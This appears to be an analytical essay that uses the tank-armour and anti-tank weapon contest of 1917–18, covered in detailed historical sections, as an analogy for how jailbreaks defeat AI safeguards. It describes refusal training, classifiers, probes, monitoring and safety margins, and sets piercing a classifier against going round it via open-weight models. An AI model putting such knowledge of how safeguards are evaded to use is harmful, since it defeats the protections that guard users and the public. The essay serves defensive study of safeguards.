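# Tank armour and anti-tank weapons in 1917–18 as a guide to how AI safeguards are defeated

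## Tank armour, AI safeguards and the prediction to be tested

The British Army first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. From then until the armistice of November 1918, British designers tried to protect tanks from German fire while the German army looked for weapons that could penetrate them. Companies that run large AI models are in a contest that is similar in some ways. They use safeguards to keep a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. Other people look for ways past those safeguards, and the companies then change them. If the steps in the wartime contest followed a rule, that rule might help to forecast the contest over AI.

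### The tank and its armour

The tank was developed to end the deadlock of trench warfare. By the end of 1914 trenches ran almost without a break from the Belgian coast to Switzerland, and Fuller (1920), in *Tanks in the Great War*, blames the combination of trench, machine-gun and barbed wire for bringing every attack to a standstill. J. F. C. Fuller was the Tank Corps' chief staff officer from December 1916 to August 1918. He was also a great enthusiast for the tank, so his judgements of its success need more caution than his figures for its weight and armour thickness. According to Fuller, soldiers crossing open ground needed protection from bullets, shell splinters and shrapnel (the balls that some shells scatter), but a man loaded down with steel plate still could not get through the wire. A vehicle on tracks could carry the plate for him and flatten the wire.

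Lieutenant-Colonel Ernest Swinton, one of several people pressing for a tank, proposed it to British headquarters in France in June 1915 as a way to destroy machine-guns. That September a committee at headquarters specified in writing that the armour must keep out concentrated rifle and machine-gun fire but need not keep out artillery fire.

The Mark I, the first tank to fight, carried plate at most 12 mm thick. By Fuller's account, this was proof against ordinary bullets, shrapnel and most shell splinters. In tactical notes of February 1916, Swinton expected a direct hit from any howitzer shell to destroy a tank, and all but the most glancing hits from a field gun's high-explosive shells to put it out of action. Mines could also blow it up. *Tanks and Tank Warfare* (Kennedy 2016), a short encyclopedia article, adds heavy machine-gun fire to the dangers, which seems at odds with the 1915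 requirement. The danger from such fire depended largely on the type of bullet.

Three marks of British heavy tank are relevant to the comparison. All three had the same outline, a crew of eight and a weight of 27 to 29 tons. Each came in a "male" version with two six-pounder guns and machine-guns, and a "female" version with only machine-guns.

| | Mark I | Mark IV | Mark V |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | September 1916 | June 1917 | Summer 1918 |
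| Thickest frontal armour | 12 mm | 12 mm | 14 mm |
| Engine | 105 hp | 105 hp | 150 hp |
| Top speed | 3.7 mph | 3.7 mph | about 4.6 mph |
| Men needed to drive | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Number built | 150 | 1,220, of which 205 were unarmed supply tanks | 400 |

The Mark I also trailed a pair of steering wheels, which were more trouble than they were worth, according to The Tank Museum's *Mark I*. The army removed them before the end of 1916. The Mark IV was the first design that could draw on combat experience. Its 8 mm plate covered more of the sides, though the front plate was no thicker. According to The Tank Museum's *The New Mark IV*, the designers also moved the petrol from unprotected fuel tanks at the very front to an armoured one low down at the rear.

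The Mark V had 2 mm more frontal armour than the Mark IV. The Tank Museum's *Mark V* treats the new engine and steering as the larger change. The Mark IV had to stop to turn, with four men working the gears and brakes, whereas one man could steer a Mark V on the move. Armour was one of several things the designers were trying to improve, and it was heavy. Fuller thought the 105 hp engine was already somewhat under-powered for its work.

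The German infantry, with artillery behind them, had three weapons to use against tanks. The K bullet, or SmK, was a 7.92 mm rifle and machine-gun bullet with a hardened steel core. The bunched charge (*geballte Ladung*) was several stick-grenade heads wired round one grenade for throwing at a tank. The 13.2 mm anti-tank rifle, the Mauser T-Gewehr, followed in 1918 and was the first rifle designed to pierce tank armour.

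### What protects a hosted AI model

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. Users send it requests over the internet but never get a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the model, are available to download, so anyone can run it outside the developer's control.

A safety layer, or safeguard, is any one measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the safeguards team at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, limits the word to technical controls that a model's provider uses against attacks specific to AI. Protecting the model's files from theft is a separate subject.

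Two of the largest AI developers describe nearly the same layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, lists training the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that act during a conversation, and later analysis of misuse patterns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with strong hacking abilities, lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline threat detection.

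In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to refuse certain kinds of request, so the refusal comes from the same system that would otherwise have answered.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how one such system works. An earlier version used separate classifiers for requests and answers, but an answer can look innocent by itself and plainly harmful next to the request that produced it. Anthropic therefore built a single classifier that reads the two together. This required 50% more computing, so the company added a probe that uses less computing and screens all traffic first. The probe looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations the model already makes as it writes, and only what it flags goes on to the classifier. A false alarm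 from the probe uses some extra computing but need not affect the user.

False alarms at the end of the process do trouble users, because the safeguard then blocks a harmless request. These false positives are hard to avoid in some fields, where requests differ by degrees and the same words may come from a criminal or from a professional hired to test a client's defences. In a later account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing programs that exploit a software flaw; lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign everyday tasks, such as debugging. The company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer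 harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Armour also had a drawback, its weight, but it had nothing like a false positive.

Account monitoring tracks what a user does over time. Much of it happens offline, after the model has answered, so it cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it helps against people who keep asking. The findings can also inform the other layers. For example, OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

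Developers combine these layers because they do not expect any one of them to hold alone. This approach is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails, with measures in training, deployment and monitoring afterwards.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many are narrow and unlock only one behaviour, which may not be dangerous if it lies inside the safety margin. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a wide range of blocked requests. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far the technique carries an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into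 a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. Because the gain is measured against current tools, a jailbreak that let a model find a serious software flaw before anyone else could would score high at first, but would score nothing once every scanner detected the flaw.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the safeguard is meant to block. This figure means little without a description of the attacker. A safeguard can more easily withstand a fixed list of prompts, which its developer may have seen before, than an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises to defeat that particular safeguard.

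When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can make a central repair by retraining the classifier or the model on its own servers, and the change applies to every user of the hosted model. Davies thought it was probably too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more feasible to respond quickly once someone has found one.

### Three claims that could fail

In this comparison, tank armour corresponds to the AI safeguard and the anti-tank weapon to the jailbreak. The tank designers correspond to the AI developer, the German army to the people attempting jailbreaks, and a new mark of tank with better plate to a strengthened safeguard. The tank counts as the defender, although it was built to attack, because the comparison concerns its armour and the weapons used against it.

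The roles also don't imply that either side was in the right, in 1917 or now. Many people look for jailbreaks to help the developer close them, and Anthropic has opened a programme through which security researchers can submit the ones they find.

An attack can defeat a protection in two ways, and much of the argument depends on the difference between them. Piercing means using a stronger form of the attack the protection was built to stop, while going round means using an attack it was not built to stop. A hard-cored bullet that penetrates plate designed against ordinary bullets pierces it. A howitzer shell that wrecks the same tank goes round the armour, even if it smashes straight through the steel, because the 1915 requirement exempted the armour from stopping shells. For AI, a better-disguised request that slips past a classifier trained to catch such requests is piercing, and switching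 from the hosted model to an open-weight one with no classifier is going round. Mud and engine failure also stopped tanks, but neither term covers them because they are not attacks.

Claim (a) is that, as a rule, each layer falls to piercing, meaning a stronger form of the attack it was built to stop. If that is right, a developer can expect the next serious threat to a safeguard to be an improved version of an attack it already blocks. The claim fails for tanks if shells and other weapons the armour was not designed to stop did most of the damage. It fails for AI if attackers generally do better by avoiding the guarded route. If it holds in one case but not the other, the war is a poor guide to AI safeguards on this point.

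Claim (b) is that the time between steps follows a pattern that carries over to AI. To test it, each interval should run from the day one side's measure is in use to the day the other side's answer is in use. Dates of invention are unsuitable because a design can wait a long time before anyone uses it. The number of months is unlikely to carry over from tanks to software, but a looser pattern might, such as which side tends to answer faster or whether the gaps lengthen as the contest goes on. Even a looser pattern would be hard to establish from three marks of tank and a few weapons, because a handful of intervals can easily show a pattern by chance. The pattern may also fail to carry over because the two kinds of defence are upgraded differently. Better plate reached the front only as factories built new tanks and the army shipped them to France, while older tanks kept the plate they had.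 A central repair to a hosted model reaches all its users together, although it does nothing for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Claim (c) is that the side that answers last holds the advantage for a while. This risks being true by definition, because if an "answer" means a measure that works, the latest answer is always ahead. An answer must therefore count from the date it was introduced, whether or not it worked, and the advantage must be measured separately. For tanks, the measure is how many the new weapon stopped or the new plate saved. For AI, it is the change in attack success rate under adaptive attack. "A while" can then mean the time until the other side's next answer is in use. The claim fails if existing weapons could already defeat new plate when it arrived, or if a new weapon reached the troops and made little difference.

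Swinton believed something close to claim (c) before any tank had fought. In his notes of February 1916, he wrote that the chance of success lay "almost entirely in its novelty" and warned that no later attack would have the same opportunity as the first, so he argued for keeping the machines secret until the army could use them all together. But he was writing about surprise, which is easy to confuse with the advantage that claim (c) describes. A weapon may do well at first because the other side doesn't expect it, or because the other side knows about it but has nothing that stops it. Likewise, a jailbreak may work because the developer hasn't heard of it yet, or because the developer has heard of it but has no repair ready.

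## How rifle bullets pierced tank armour and how the armour was thickened

An ordinary German rifle bullet was lead inside a thin metal jacket, and it broke up when it hit hard steel. The armour of the first tanks depended on this. The Germans could get through the armour by firing the same bullet backwards, giving it a hard core, or building a bigger rifle. All three count as piercing, because the designers had built the armour to stop rifle fire.

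### The reversed bullet

A soldier could make a reversed bullet by pulling the bullet out of its cartridge and putting it back blunt end first, usually with a little more powder. *Armour Plate*, a signed article in the 1922 *Encyclopædia Britannica*, describes how a bullet fired this way held together and punched a small cylinder of steel out of the plate. British experimenters tried nickel, chromium, manganese, vanadium and several other alloying metals, but even the best steel had to be at least half an inch (12.7 mm) thick to stop a reversed bullet at short range.

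Even when a plate stopped the bullet, the people behind it could be injured. The impact sends a shock wave through the steel, and when the wave reflects off the inner face it pulls the metal there apart. Very hard steel tends to crack under that pull and throw flakes into the vehicle, which engineers call spalling. According to the Ditsong National Museum of Military History's *An introduction to some of the Anti-Tank Weapons in the collection*, a reversed bullet fired from about 100 m went through the 6 mm parts of a Mark I but not the 12 mm parts. There it threw metal off the inside, which seldom killed anyone but injured faces and eyes. The museum drew on a general book and several web pages, so these figures are weaker evidence than a trial report would be.

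Andrew (2016), in *Anti-Tank Weapons in the First World War*, describes two drawbacks of the blunt cartridges. Machine-guns could hardly feed them, so in practice only riflemen could use them. The bullet's jacket could also stick in a hot barrel, and the next shot might then burst the barrel or the bolt.

It is uncertain whether anyone fired reversed bullets at tanks. Andrew and the Ditsong museum both assume that it happened. Two users of the Great War Forum, egbert and centurion (2010), argued about it. egbert denied it outright, having found no mention of it in thousands of German documents, and said that the archive research in Fasse (2007), *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“*, a Berlin dissertation on how the German army fought tanks, also found no support for the story. centurion disagreed with much of this but described a trial in which reversing the bullet made a difference only at suicidally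 close range.

The bullet existed by 1915, before there were any tanks, when it defeated sample shields that Vickers had made for British infantry. The tank's designers knew about it when they chose their plate, so it influenced the armour even if no tank crew ever came under fire from it.

### The K bullet

The K bullet had the same outside dimensions as the ordinary bullet, so the same rifles and machine-guns could fire it. It had a pointed core of hardened tungsten steel, 30 mm long and 6 mm wide, inside a layer of lead and a mild-steel jacket. When the bullet hit a plate, the jacket and lead broke up and the core carried on. According to *Armour Plate*, the outer parts seemed to work like the cap on a naval shell, a cover of softer metal that helps the hard point get through. The core made a clean hole, whereas the reversed bullet knocked out a cylinder of steel.

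The K bullet did worse at very short range. A bullet can wobble early in its flight, and a core that arrives tilted is more likely to fail. According to *Armour Plate*, the K bullet was too unsteady to be effective within 60 yards (55 m), or within a longer distance if the rifle's barrel was worn. Beyond that, it took at least half an inch of the best steel to stop a square hit. The Ditsong museum says the bullet was effective only up to about 100 m. Taken literally, these figures mean it worked only across a band less than 50 m deep, but the limits cannot have been that sharp. A Bavarian division's report of 23 April 1917, quoted in the forum discussion, says that K ammunition could knock out tanks at close range.

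The K bullet is commonly said to have had a one-in-three chance of piercing 12 to 13 mm of armour at up to 100 m. Armour of that thickness was fairly good protection against a single rifleman, but much less good against a machine-gun. If every hit had an independent one-in-three chance, ten hits would get at least one bullet through 98% of the time. Real hits were not independent, since a bad angle or an unusually good plate would affect a whole burst, but a long burst could still put some bullets through plate that usually stopped a single one.

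### Which parts of the tank had thicker plate

Accounts disagree about the thickness of the armour, partly because some give the thickest plate on the tank and others the plate on its sides. Fuller gives a maximum of 12 mm for the Mark I, a thickness that many later accounts present as new to the Mark IV. For the Mark I, centurion gives only 10 mm. But Fuller adds in a footnote that the Mark I's sponsons, the armoured boxes that projected from its sides and held the guns, had only 10 mm of armour and did not keep out armour-piercing bullets. The most likely explanation is that both figures are right but refer to different plates, with 12 mm at the front and 10 mm or less at the sides.

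The Mark IV had better side armour, but sources disagree on its exact thickness. The Tank Museum mentions 8 mm, while the Ditsong museum describes the armour as mostly 12 mm. Forgotten Weapons' *Could a Tankgewehr Really Take Out a British MkIV Tank?*, which accompanies a modern firing test, lists British plates of 6, 8 and 12 mm. A tank with all three could have had 8 mm on some parts of its sides and 12 mm on others, so both museums may be right. The ranges in this table reflect such disagreements.

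| Part of the tank | Mark I | Mark IV | Mark V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 12 mm | 12 mm | 14 mm |
| Sides, including sponsons | 8–10 mm | 8–12 mm | 12–14 mm |
| Roof and belly | 5–6 mm | 5–8 mm | 8 mm |

Some lists give 2 mm more for the front of the Mark IV and the Mark V.

There are three explanations for the thicker sides. Andrew says the British expected armour-piercing bullets and had seen reversed bullets damage the sides of earlier tanks. centurion links the change to K bullets that pierced Mark I tanks at the Battle of Arras, which began in April 1917. But the Mark IV went into action that June, which left very little time to redesign the armour, make the plate and ship finished tanks to France. Another forum user, citing a book by the historian Glanfield, says the designers misunderstood a report from naval armoured-car officers. The officers had reported that reversed bullets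 did better only against one manufacturer's steel, but the designers later thickened the sides from 8 to 12 mm anyway, which added a great deal of weight. Andrew's explanation fits the dates best, though part of it depends on the disputed claim that reversed bullets were used against tanks.

Half-inch plate weighs 20 lb per square foot, too much for a soldier to carry as a shield along with his rifle and equipment. Thickening 30 square metres of a tank's plate from 8 to 12 mm adds more than 900 kg, and the Mark IV had no stronger engine to move the extra weight.

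Besides being thick enough, the plate had to be soft enough for workers to cut and drill, then very hard after heat treatment, but still tough enough not to crack when a bullet struck near an edge. Manufacturers mostly used steel with 3 to 4% nickel and 1.5 to 2% chromium. According to *Armour Plate*, they used their own rifle ranges to fire German bullets at every plate, under government supervision, before building it into a tank.

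Andrew probably overstates the case in writing that the German army was shocked at Messines, in June 1917, to find the K bullet ineffective against the Mark IV. The tank's thickest plate, at 12 mm, was slightly thinner than the half-inch that *Armour Plate* treats as the minimum. *New Armour Plate*, a newspaper report of 1929, gives 14 mm as the thickness that had until then kept out the ordinary armour-piercing bullet. Any 8 mm plate was well below both figures. Andrew also quotes an order issued before the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, in which General Ludendorff, who directed German operations, still considered machine-guns with armour-piercing ammunition "quite capable of engaging tanks with good effect" at short range.

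The K bullet was unreliable against the Mark IV but not useless. By the 1929 standard, the Mark V was the first of the three marks whose front could be expected to stop the bullet.

### Bullet splash

Thicker plate did little to stop bullet splash, one of the crew's most common troubles. Builders riveted the plates to a frame, which left narrow gaps between them. When a bullet broke up near a joint, lead from its core, and sometimes steel, squeezed through the gap and sprayed the people inside. Andrew describes splash as rarely fatal unless it cut an artery in the neck, but it could blind a man. A commenter at Forgotten Weapons notes that the British and French issued chain-mail masks to tank drivers.

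Splash is easy to confuse with spalling because both threw hot metal into the crew's faces. Spalling fragments come from the plate, so thicker or tougher steel helps. Splash comes from the bullet, and reducing it takes tighter or fewer joints. *Armour Plate* notes that warship builders used the largest plates they could because the joint was the weakest part of any armour.

Splash doesn't fit well under either piercing the armour or going round it. The designers had planned for attacks of this kind and at least this strength. Ordinary bullets didn't pierce the plates, but they still hurt the crew because of a fault in how the armour fitted together.

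### The 13.2 mm rifle

Andrew quotes a German assessment that infantry were useless against the better tanks unless they had armour-piercing bullets. It suggested a heavier bullet with a stronger charge. The 7.92 mm rifle could not take a much heavier bullet or a much stronger charge, so the army needed a new weapon.

The Australian War Memorial's *Mauser T-Gewehr Anti Tank Rifle* describes the 13.2 mm anti-tank rifle as little more than an enlarged version of the infantry rifle. It was a single-shot, bolt-action weapon about 1.7 m long. It weighed about 18 kg with its bipod and had nothing to soften the recoil. Two men operated it, the gunner carrying 20 cartridges and the loader 72. The cartridge came from a planned heavy machine-gun for use against tanks and aircraft. Its bullet was built much like the K bullet but was far bigger. It was 63 mm long and weighed 51.5 g, including a hardened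 steel core of 26 g.

Mauser made about 15,800 of the rifles, according to both the collectors' web page *WW1 Anti-Tank rifles* and the Ditsong museum. Other counts range from 14,700 made by the Armistice to 16,900 including those made in 1919. More than 4,600 had reached the Western Front by mid-September 1918, about four months after troops received the first ones, according to American Rifleman's *The First Panzerjäger* (2018).

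British testers tried captured examples. In one trial, according to Andrew, who relies on later publications, they clamped two 12 mm sponson doors together with a small gap between them. A shot from about 60 m went through both. A second, fired from 110 m and apparently at 50° from head-on, ricocheted. The third, aimed at a single door from 110 m, went high but pierced the soft steel at the top of the door and 12 mm of armour behind it. In late October and early November 1918, the Mechanical Warfare Department, which supplied the army's tanks, ran three more trials. The bullet pierced 28 mm of armour at 45 m when it struck head-on but was less effective against angled plate.

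A bullet that strikes at an angle has more steel to get through. At 50° from head-on, 24 mm of plate is about 37 mm thick along the bullet's path, and the point may also skid along the surface before it can dig in. British heavy tanks got little benefit from this because nearly all the plate around the crew was vertical, so a rifleman in front of the tank or beside it could expect a fairly square shot. His bullet would strike at more of an angle if the tank was crossing his front diagonally.

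The usual published claims are lower than the British result:

| Source | Armour pierced head-on |
|---|---|
| British trials of late 1918, in Andrew | 28 mm at 45 m |
| Ditsong museum | 26 mm at 100 m, 18 mm at 500 m |
| American Rifleman | 22 mm at 100 m |
| *WW1 Anti-Tank rifles* | 20 mm at 100 m, 15 mm at 300 m |

The shorter range of the British tests cannot explain the whole gap. In the Ditsong figures, the bullet loses 8 mm of penetration over 400 m. For range alone to explain the gap, penetration would have to fall from 28 to 20 mm within 55 m, and a heavy bullet does not slow down that quickly. The figures probably refer to different plates or different standards of success. A tester can call a thickness "pierced" after one shot gets through or only after most of them do, and the published claims omit the standard used. The Ditsong figures are also less independent than they look,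 because the museum lists web encyclopedia pages among its references.

The choice of figure made little difference for the tanks, because even the lowest claim, 15 mm at 300 m, exceeds the 14 mm usually given for the front of the Mark V. A few French tanks had thicker plate in places. American Rifleman gives up to 17 mm for the sides of the Saint-Chamond and up to 22 mm for the small Renault FT. Some later French Schneiders had an extra 5.5 mm plate set a little in front of the main armour. Spacing plates this way makes a bullet less effective, although the clamped doors in the British trial were still pierced despite the small gap between them.

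The Mark V first fought in the summer of 1918, a little after the first anti-tank rifles reached German troops, so the Germans already had a weapon that could pierce its new plate. This counts against claim (c), that the side answering last holds the advantage for a while, because the newer armour was already out of date when it entered combat. However, the Mark V's designers had been working against the K bullet, and the trials measured only how well the rifle pierced steel on a range.

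### Comparing the two bullets

A bullet's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed, gives a rough idea of how much stronger the new attack was. American Rifleman gives the K bullet's speed as 2,575 feet per second (785 m/s), and its mass is usually listed as about 11.5 g. The larger bullet left the barrel at almost the same speed. Andrew reports two test shots at 779 and 781 m/s, and other sources give 785 to 790 m/s. The Australian War Memorial's figure of 3,000 feet per second (914 m/s) is well outside this range and probably a mistake.

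The 13.2 mm bullet had a mass of 51.5 g and a speed of 785 m/s, so its energy was ½ × 0.0515 × 785², or about 15,900 joules. The K bullet had the same speed but a mass of only 11.5 g, so its energy was ½ × 0.0115 × 785², or about 3,540 joules. The larger bullet had 4.5 times the energy, entirely because of its greater mass.

A wider bullet also has to make a wider hole. The volume of steel in its way is its cross-sectional area times the plate's thickness, so energy per unit of area is a fairer comparison. The 13.2 mm bullet is 1.67 times as wide as the 7.92 mm one, so it has 2.78 times the area.

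| | K bullet | 13.2 mm bullet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 11.5 g | 51.5 g | 4.5 |
| Muzzle energy | 3,540 J | 15,900 J | 4.5 |
| Cross-section | 49 mm² | 137 mm² | 2.78 |
| Energy per mm² | 72 J | 116 J | 1.6 |

The advantage shrinks from 4.5 times to 1.6 times. If the figure for the K bullet's mass is off by a gram either way, the second ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.8. If the thickness a bullet can pierce rises in proportion to its energy per area, a bullet with 1.6 times as much should pierce about 20 mm where the K bullet pierces 12 or 13 mm. This matches the lowest claim for the rifle at 100 m, but partly by luck, because the K bullet pierced 12 or 13 mm only one time in three, and the claim for the rifle doesn't include a success rate.

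The measure uses the speed at the muzzle, although both bullets slow down on the way to the tank, the heavier one more gradually. It also uses the whole bullet, although the jacket and lead break up on the plate and the core does most of the piercing. The K bullet's core was only 6 mm wide and would have weighed less than 7 g even as a solid cylinder with no point. A better comparison would use the energy and width of the two cores alone. The measure also leaves out the plate's angle and hardness, any wobble in flight, and the chance that a core shatters.

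Armour makers of the time did not much trust such calculations either. *Armour Plate* calls their theories "sadly misleading" and says they advanced by trial and error, which is why they fired at every plate before it went into a tank.

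## How long each answer took, and why

A delay between one side's measure and the other side's answer can come from any of five stages: noticing the weakness, designing an answer, producing it, issuing it, and getting soldiers to use it. For example, a bullet that pierced a plate on a test range became a danger to tanks only after someone noticed that it worked against them, factories made enough of it, the army got it to the right trenches, and soldiers were willing to stand and fire it.

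| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1915 | The British army approves an armour-piercing rifle bullet, before any tank has fought |
| 15 September 1916 | Tanks go into action for the first time |
| 19 September 1916 | British headquarters in France orders 1,000 more |
| Autumn 1916 | German troops hold a captured tank near Gueudecourt for about a fortnight |
| March 1917 | Factories start building the Mark IV |
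| 11 April 1917 | K bullets pierce tanks at Bullecourt |
| 7 June 1917 | The Mark IV first fights, at Messines |
| 30 November 1917 | A German counter-attack near Cambrai captures many tanks |
| April–May 1918 | German troops receive the first 13.2 mm anti-tank rifles |
| 4 July 1918 | The British capture one of the rifles at Hamel, where Mark Vs are in action |
| 22 July 1918 | Ludendorff tells his army to take tanks more seriously |
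| 26 August 1918 | Anti-tank rifle bullets wound five men in one British tank |

The first tank action came 208 days before Bullecourt, Bullecourt came 57 days before Messines, and Messines came 392 days before Hamel. The dates are firm, but none of the three intervals is a good measure of how long either army needed to respond.

### The first tanks to Bullecourt: 208 days

For most of this time the Germans had no tanks to shoot at. Schaefer (2018) points out in *The Devil Is Coming* that only a few German units met tanks in September 1916. According to Fuller, the British used tanks on several days up to 13 November, then not again in France until the Battle of Arras opened on 9 April 1917. For those 147 days, no German soldier could have tried a new bullet on a tank in battle, however early his army had thought of it.

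Fuller reports that the German army held a captured tank near Gueudecourt, on the Somme, for about fourteen days that autumn and still formed "a most inaccurate idea of it". Its instructions that winter assumed that tanks depended largely on roads, would approach in daylight, and were proof against machine-gun fire. The last mistake mattered most, since machine-guns with armour-piercing bullets were, in Fuller's view, the best weapon the Germans could have used against tanks at the time. The army also questioned prisoners and circulated the resulting sketches, some of them grotesque.

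Fuller sums up the German attitude as "stupidity tempered with ridicule". He was a Tank Corps staff officer and his book argues for replacing mass armies with machines, so he had a motive to present the enemy's generals as too backward to understand a tank. Fasse calls the story of a technophobic, blundering German command a myth promoted between the wars, and his dissertation sets out to test it against the main tank battles.

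It is also unclear how much anyone could have learned from the Gueudecourt tank. *The actions of the tanks at the Battle of Bullecourt* (Brown and Brooks, 2023) describes a tank that the Germans took in April 1917 as the first they could examine securely. That conflicts with Fuller, unless the Gueudecourt tank lay somewhere too exposed for proper tests. Firing at its plates would have revealed the weakness only if someone nearby had K bullets.

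Andrew dates the first issue of the K bullet to April or May 1917, but some German machine-gunners must have had it by early April, because it was already in their orders at Bullecourt. The idea was older than the tank. According to *303 inch Armour Piercing*, a web page on British ammunition, the British army approved its own armour-piercing rifle bullet in December 1915, after troops asked for something to defeat the steel plates that protected German snipers and field guns. *German troops using the minenwerfer as an anti-tank gun in October 1918*, a Weapons and Warfare web article that is weak evidence by itself, gives the K bullet a similar origin. If that is right, the Germans had little or no design work left to do when tanks appeared, but they still had to learn that the bullet worked on a tank, and perhaps to get enough bullets.

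Bullecourt was a village in the Hindenburg Line, a heavily fortified German position. The British planned to send twelve tanks ahead of Australian infantry instead of the usual moving curtain of shellfire. General Otto von Moser, who commanded the German corps there, wrote in his diary on 8 April that his side had no experience yet of fighting tanks effectively. When his outposts heard engines in the early hours of 11 April, he repeated his instructions that anti-tank guns and artillery were to fire at any tank in sight, and machine-gunners were to use K bullets when the tanks came closer.

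Tank 799 lost its way in the dark and crossed a German trench. As it tried to manoeuvre, a lieutenant named Schabel fired about 1,200 armour-piercing rounds at it from a machine-gun roughly 150 m away, and it burst into flames. Armour-piercing bullets also cut through the hull of tank 590 and ruptured its fuel tank, although shells were hitting 590 at about the same time. An Australian private who watched tank 586 saw bullets bouncing off it "like hail stones". Those may have been ordinary bullets. Even the armour-piercing K bullet often failed against thicker plate, which would help to explain why Schabel fired so many.

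Fuller writes that the Germans discovered from two captured tanks that their newest bullets would go through the sides and sponsons, and that they then ordered all infantry to carry some. Brown and Brooks mention the same order but cite Fuller for it, so their account isn't independent evidence. "Discovered" is probably too strong, given what Moser had already told his machine-gunners. At least one German headquarters expected the bullets to penetrate before the battle confirmed it, and the order spread that knowledge to everyone else.

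Fuller is unreliable on the battle itself. He says two tanks entered villages well behind the German line, but Brown and Brooks matched serial numbers in German photographs to wrecks in aerial pictures and found that the tanks had stopped far short of the villages. They also quote a later article in which Fuller said it didn't matter whether the story was true, because the Tank Corps had believed it and based its tactics at Cambrai on it.

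The Germans' main mistake after Bullecourt was to judge future tanks by a model that the British were already replacing. They were right that the K bullet could pierce the tanks then in service, because the Mark I's sponsons did not keep it out. A common explanation is that the bullet looked better than it was because the tanks at Bullecourt were Mark IIs, built for training from softer, unhardened steel. Some of them were training tanks. Fuller says that the army stripped the training grounds of England and France to gather just 60 tanks for Arras, and Brown and Brooks describe the tanks at Bullecourt as obsolete Mark Is and training Mark IIs. But the claim about the steel is unproven, since neither account mentions it and Fuller says the Mark II differed from the Mark I only in minor improvements.

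The Germans moved fast once they noticed the weakness. On 23 April, twelve days after Bullecourt, the British used eleven refitted tanks near Monchy and Rœux, and armour-piercing bullets caused serious casualties in five of them. Fuller calls these bullets the backbone of the German anti-tank defence by then. One tank commander, who had four men hit, thought the enemy had had time to send for a supply during the three hours or so he spent in Rœux. If he was right, the bullets were still scarce in the front line but available close behind it. The K bullet fitted existing rifles and machine-guns, so the Germans didn't have to build a new weapon or train new crews.

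### Bullecourt to Messines: 57 days

The Mark IV, which had better side armour, went into action at Messines 57 days after Bullecourt. The thicker plate was already part of the design before Bullecourt, since The Tank Museum dates the start of production to March 1917, between 11 and 41 days before that battle. The 57 days are therefore not the time the British took to respond to the K bullet.

The tanks themselves had been on order for much longer. *The Development and Use of Armoured Vehicles in the First World War* (Hill, 2020) reports that Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, asked for five times the original number within hours of the first tank attack, and that his staff ordered 1,000 at a conference four days later. The designers must have chosen thicker plate before production began, but the exact date is uncertain. It may have been after Haig's order, which was for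 a quantity of tanks and need not have specified their armour. Counting from that order, the new tank took 261 days to reach a battlefield, more than four times the 57-day figure.

History of War's *Mark IV Tank (UK)* describes the new armour as a special steel designed to keep out K bullets. The steel may have kept them out, but if the bullet was as new in April 1917 as Andrew believes, the tank's designers can hardly have known about it when they chose the plate. Andrew's explanation that they expected some kind of armour-piercing fire is more plausible. This did not take much foresight, since their own army had had an armour-piercing bullet since 1915.

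They also had to decide early because of the way factories worked. Major-General Hugh Elles, who commanded the Tank Corps, explains why in his introduction to *The Tank Corps* by Williams-Ellis and Williams-Ellis (1919). Men at the front wanted better designs quickly, but bulk production in England needed orders long in advance and materials were hard to get. Stopping a production line to change the design could reduce output by more than the improvement was worth. The Tank Museum's *Building the Mark IV* adds that tanks competed with ships, aircraft, guns and shells for skilled labour, materials and railway transport, and were by no means the highest priority.

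A gearbox that let one person drive the tank was ready in March 1917, too late for the Mark IV, which was just entering production. The army had to wait for the Mark V, which was in action at Hamel some fifteen months later. If the designers had waited for proof that German bullets could pierce a tank, thicker plate might have been delayed just as long.

The Mark IV was behind schedule, and Brown and Brooks blame production delays for the use of older tanks at Bullecourt. If the new tanks had arrived in time, the Germans would have first tried the K bullet on a large scale against armour designed to resist such bullets. The interval between the German attack and the British answer would then have been zero or even negative, without anybody having designed or built anything faster.

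The two tank battalions at Messines received 36 Mark IVs each in May, plus four spares. These 76 tanks were about one in thirteen of the fighting Mark IVs that Britain eventually built. On the second day of the battle, two tanks were stuck near Joye farm. German infantry tried repeatedly to advance on them from 6.30 in the morning until British artillery dispersed the attackers at 11.30. Fuller says that the Germans fired a large number of armour-piercing bullets and that none penetrated. This supports Elles's remark that the K bullet had had "a very short innings", but it was one fight, at ranges that Fuller does not give, and it does not show that the Mark IV was safe from K bullets everywhere.

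### Messines to Hamel: 392 days

The third interval ends on 4 July 1918, when the British first captured an anti-tank rifle and so found out about the weapon. It should end earlier, when German troops first had the rifle. Andrew says that it entered service in April, and American Rifleman's account implies that the first rifles reached troops around the middle of May. By those dates, the Germans took between about 300 and 340 days from the first use of the Mark IV to answer it with the rifle. Fuller says that only certain divisions had the rifle by the time of Hamel, so even this range only measures how long the first few rifles took to arrive.

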